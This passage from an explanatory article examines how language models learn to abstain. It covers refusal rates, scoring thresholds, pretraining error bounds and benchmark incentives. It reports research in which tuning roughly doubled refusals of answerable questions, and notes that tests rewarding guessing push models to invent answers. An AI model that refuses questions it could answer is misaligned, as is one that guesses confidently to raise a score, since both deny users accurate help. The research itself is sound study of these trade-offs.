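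Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, a fairer test because it also includes answerable questions. They compared ordinary tuning with Recall Rewrite, whose training data include refusals where too little known content remained. The refusal rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
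|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with an invented noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the refusals of answerable questions in each case. The share of correct decisions changed by only −2 to +4 points, so the model mostly just refused more often and was little better at distinguishing which questions to refuse. Some of the extra refusals may have been right, because a four-billion-parameter model hasn't learned the answer to every answerable question.

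A refusal can also be false. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, one of Zhang's models replied that it is impossible to know, but he died in Paris. The researchers had trained it on refusals from a list of 16 phrases, several of which claim that nobody knows the answer. Training it to say "I don't know" instead would have avoided this error.

### Signals the model could use

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some sign of what it knows. The wording of a question provides a weak sign. Zhang's team measured the base models' perplexity on the questions alone. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for the model to predict. In 13 of 15 comparisons, average perplexity was lower for questions the model answered correctly than for the others. For LLaMA 7B on ParaRel, the averages were 45.8 for correctly answered questions and 52.1 for the others.

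The averages are so close that perplexity would sort individual questions poorly. Perplexity also reflects how familiar the question is, and Oberlehner's name may appear many times in a model's training data without the model learning his birthplace.

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can be more informative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A base model's probabilities may therefore help indicate whether its answer is correct, and later training may make them less reliable. This may not carry over to recalling a fact such as a birthplace, which is harder than choosing among four options.

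### Rewarding the model's own answers

To write supervised labels, a developer must decide in advance which questions the model can answer. Reinforcement learning removes this step by scoring the model's own answers. A model that has learned where Oberlehner was born earns points for answering, while one that guesses a different town each time loses points on most of its guesses.

The scoring rule determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

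$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (Kalai's team give the penalty as 2, which doesn't match their own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.60 - 0.40 \times 3 = -0.60$ | Abstain |
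| 75% | $0.75 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$ | Either |
| 90% | $0.90 - 0.10 \times 3 = 0.60$ | Answer |

A model that gives "Vienna" a 60% chance should therefore abstain. If wrong answers carry no penalty, $t$ is zero and the model should answer even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. When Kang and colleagues let a model abstain without penalty, their rewards followed the same rule with $t = 0.6$.

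If a model has no signal of which facts it knows, the reward can't supply one. In the earlier example, the model can date 60 of 100 churches. If it can't tell which 60, every answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its best policy is then to abstain on all 100 at a threshold of $t = 0.75$, withholding 60 years it knows, and to answer all 100 at $t = 0.5$, inventing 40. A model that can tell which ones it knows would answer only those 60 at either threshold.

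Reinforcement learning has practical limits too. Somebody still has to check the answers, which is harder when the answer is a biography with 30 claims than when it is a single year. And as Goldberg pointed out, the model must occasionally abstain before training can reward it for doing so.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to refuse questions whose answers they don't know, after finding that supervised tuning for honesty often generalized poorly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also used reinforcement learning, in a method called "reinforced hesitation". Both approaches still depend on how well a model generalizes to questions outside its training data.

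### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination originates before tuning. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation for the origin of such errors compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and the other half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain level. If it can't separate true birthdays from false ones, it will also produce false ones when it writes. Roughly,

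$$\text{error rate when writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when judging}$$

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers derive a more specific limit. It depends on the singleton rate $s$, the share of training examples whose question appears only once in the data with an answer. This share estimates how often the next question will be one the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

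$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons and $\delta$ is zero, the limit is about 18%. With one million examples it falls to about 8%, so the result is most informative for very large datasets.

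The limit applies even if the training data contain no errors, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. The researchers point out that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Pretraining rewards matching such text, so later training has to teach the model to abstain.

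### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach models to say they don't know because developers want high scores on tests that count only right answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. On a test that gives no such credit, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

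They propose adding the threshold rule to existing benchmarks and stating $t$ in each question's instructions. They think a separate hallucination test would not be enough because most other tests would still reward guessing. If the threshold is stated, one model could do well under both small and large penalties. Otherwise, a bold model does better when the penalty is small and a cautious one when it is large. Stating the threshold would also let researchers check whether a model answers less often as the penalty rises.

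This part of the argument is based on incentives and does not include an experiment that changes the grading and measures the result. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both parts of the explanation. Benchmark scores are also different from training rewards, so the effect depends on how strongly developers select data, rewards and models to raise those scores.

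Even if the account is right, it leaves two effects for the knowledge gap to explain. One is that a model can start making errors on known facts while learning new ones. For example, it can lose the fact that Milan is in Italy, which it has seen many times, unlike a birthday that appears once in the corpus. Neither rare facts nor grading would explain that loss.

Tuning data also change how a model responds to facts it never learned. Pretraining can explain why the base model doesn't know Oberlehner's birthplace and guesses anyway. But in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the training responses alone determined whether the tuned model guessed or abstained. Becker's team likewise got very different numbers of false claims from one base model using only supervised tuning. Benchmark grading did not contribute to those differences, though later stages of training could strengthen or reverse them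 in a commercial assistant.

### What later training changed in two model families

Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct from each stage of tuning. Each version wrote biographies of the same 500 people. The numbers of false claims are calculated from the other figures.

| Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims (approximate) | Share supported |
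|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% |
| Preference tuning | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% |

Preference tuning produced most of the additional refusals. It removed about 4,300 false claims, but the biographies the model still wrote contained about 21 false claims each, almost as many as before. Supported claims per biography rose from about 9 to 17. Presumably the model now declined to write about many obscure people and wrote more fully about the others.

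Reinforcement learning added only 29 refusals but reduced false claims to about 17 per biography. The stages differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible. On Becker's other set of 500 subjects, where refusals never exceeded 29, the share of supported claims changed little, from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. Much of the improvement in biographies therefore seems to come from refusals. The results also show that later training doesn't always push a model towards guessing.

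OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a larger shift between two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. That is a far better trade-off than LLaMA 7B's on ParaRel, where it gave 26 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. However, the two comparisons use different questions, and the OpenAI models may differ in much more than their training to abstain. o4-mini would still rank first by accuracy.

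The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. At a threshold of 0.75, it would score −56 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −201, while a model that declined every question would score zero.
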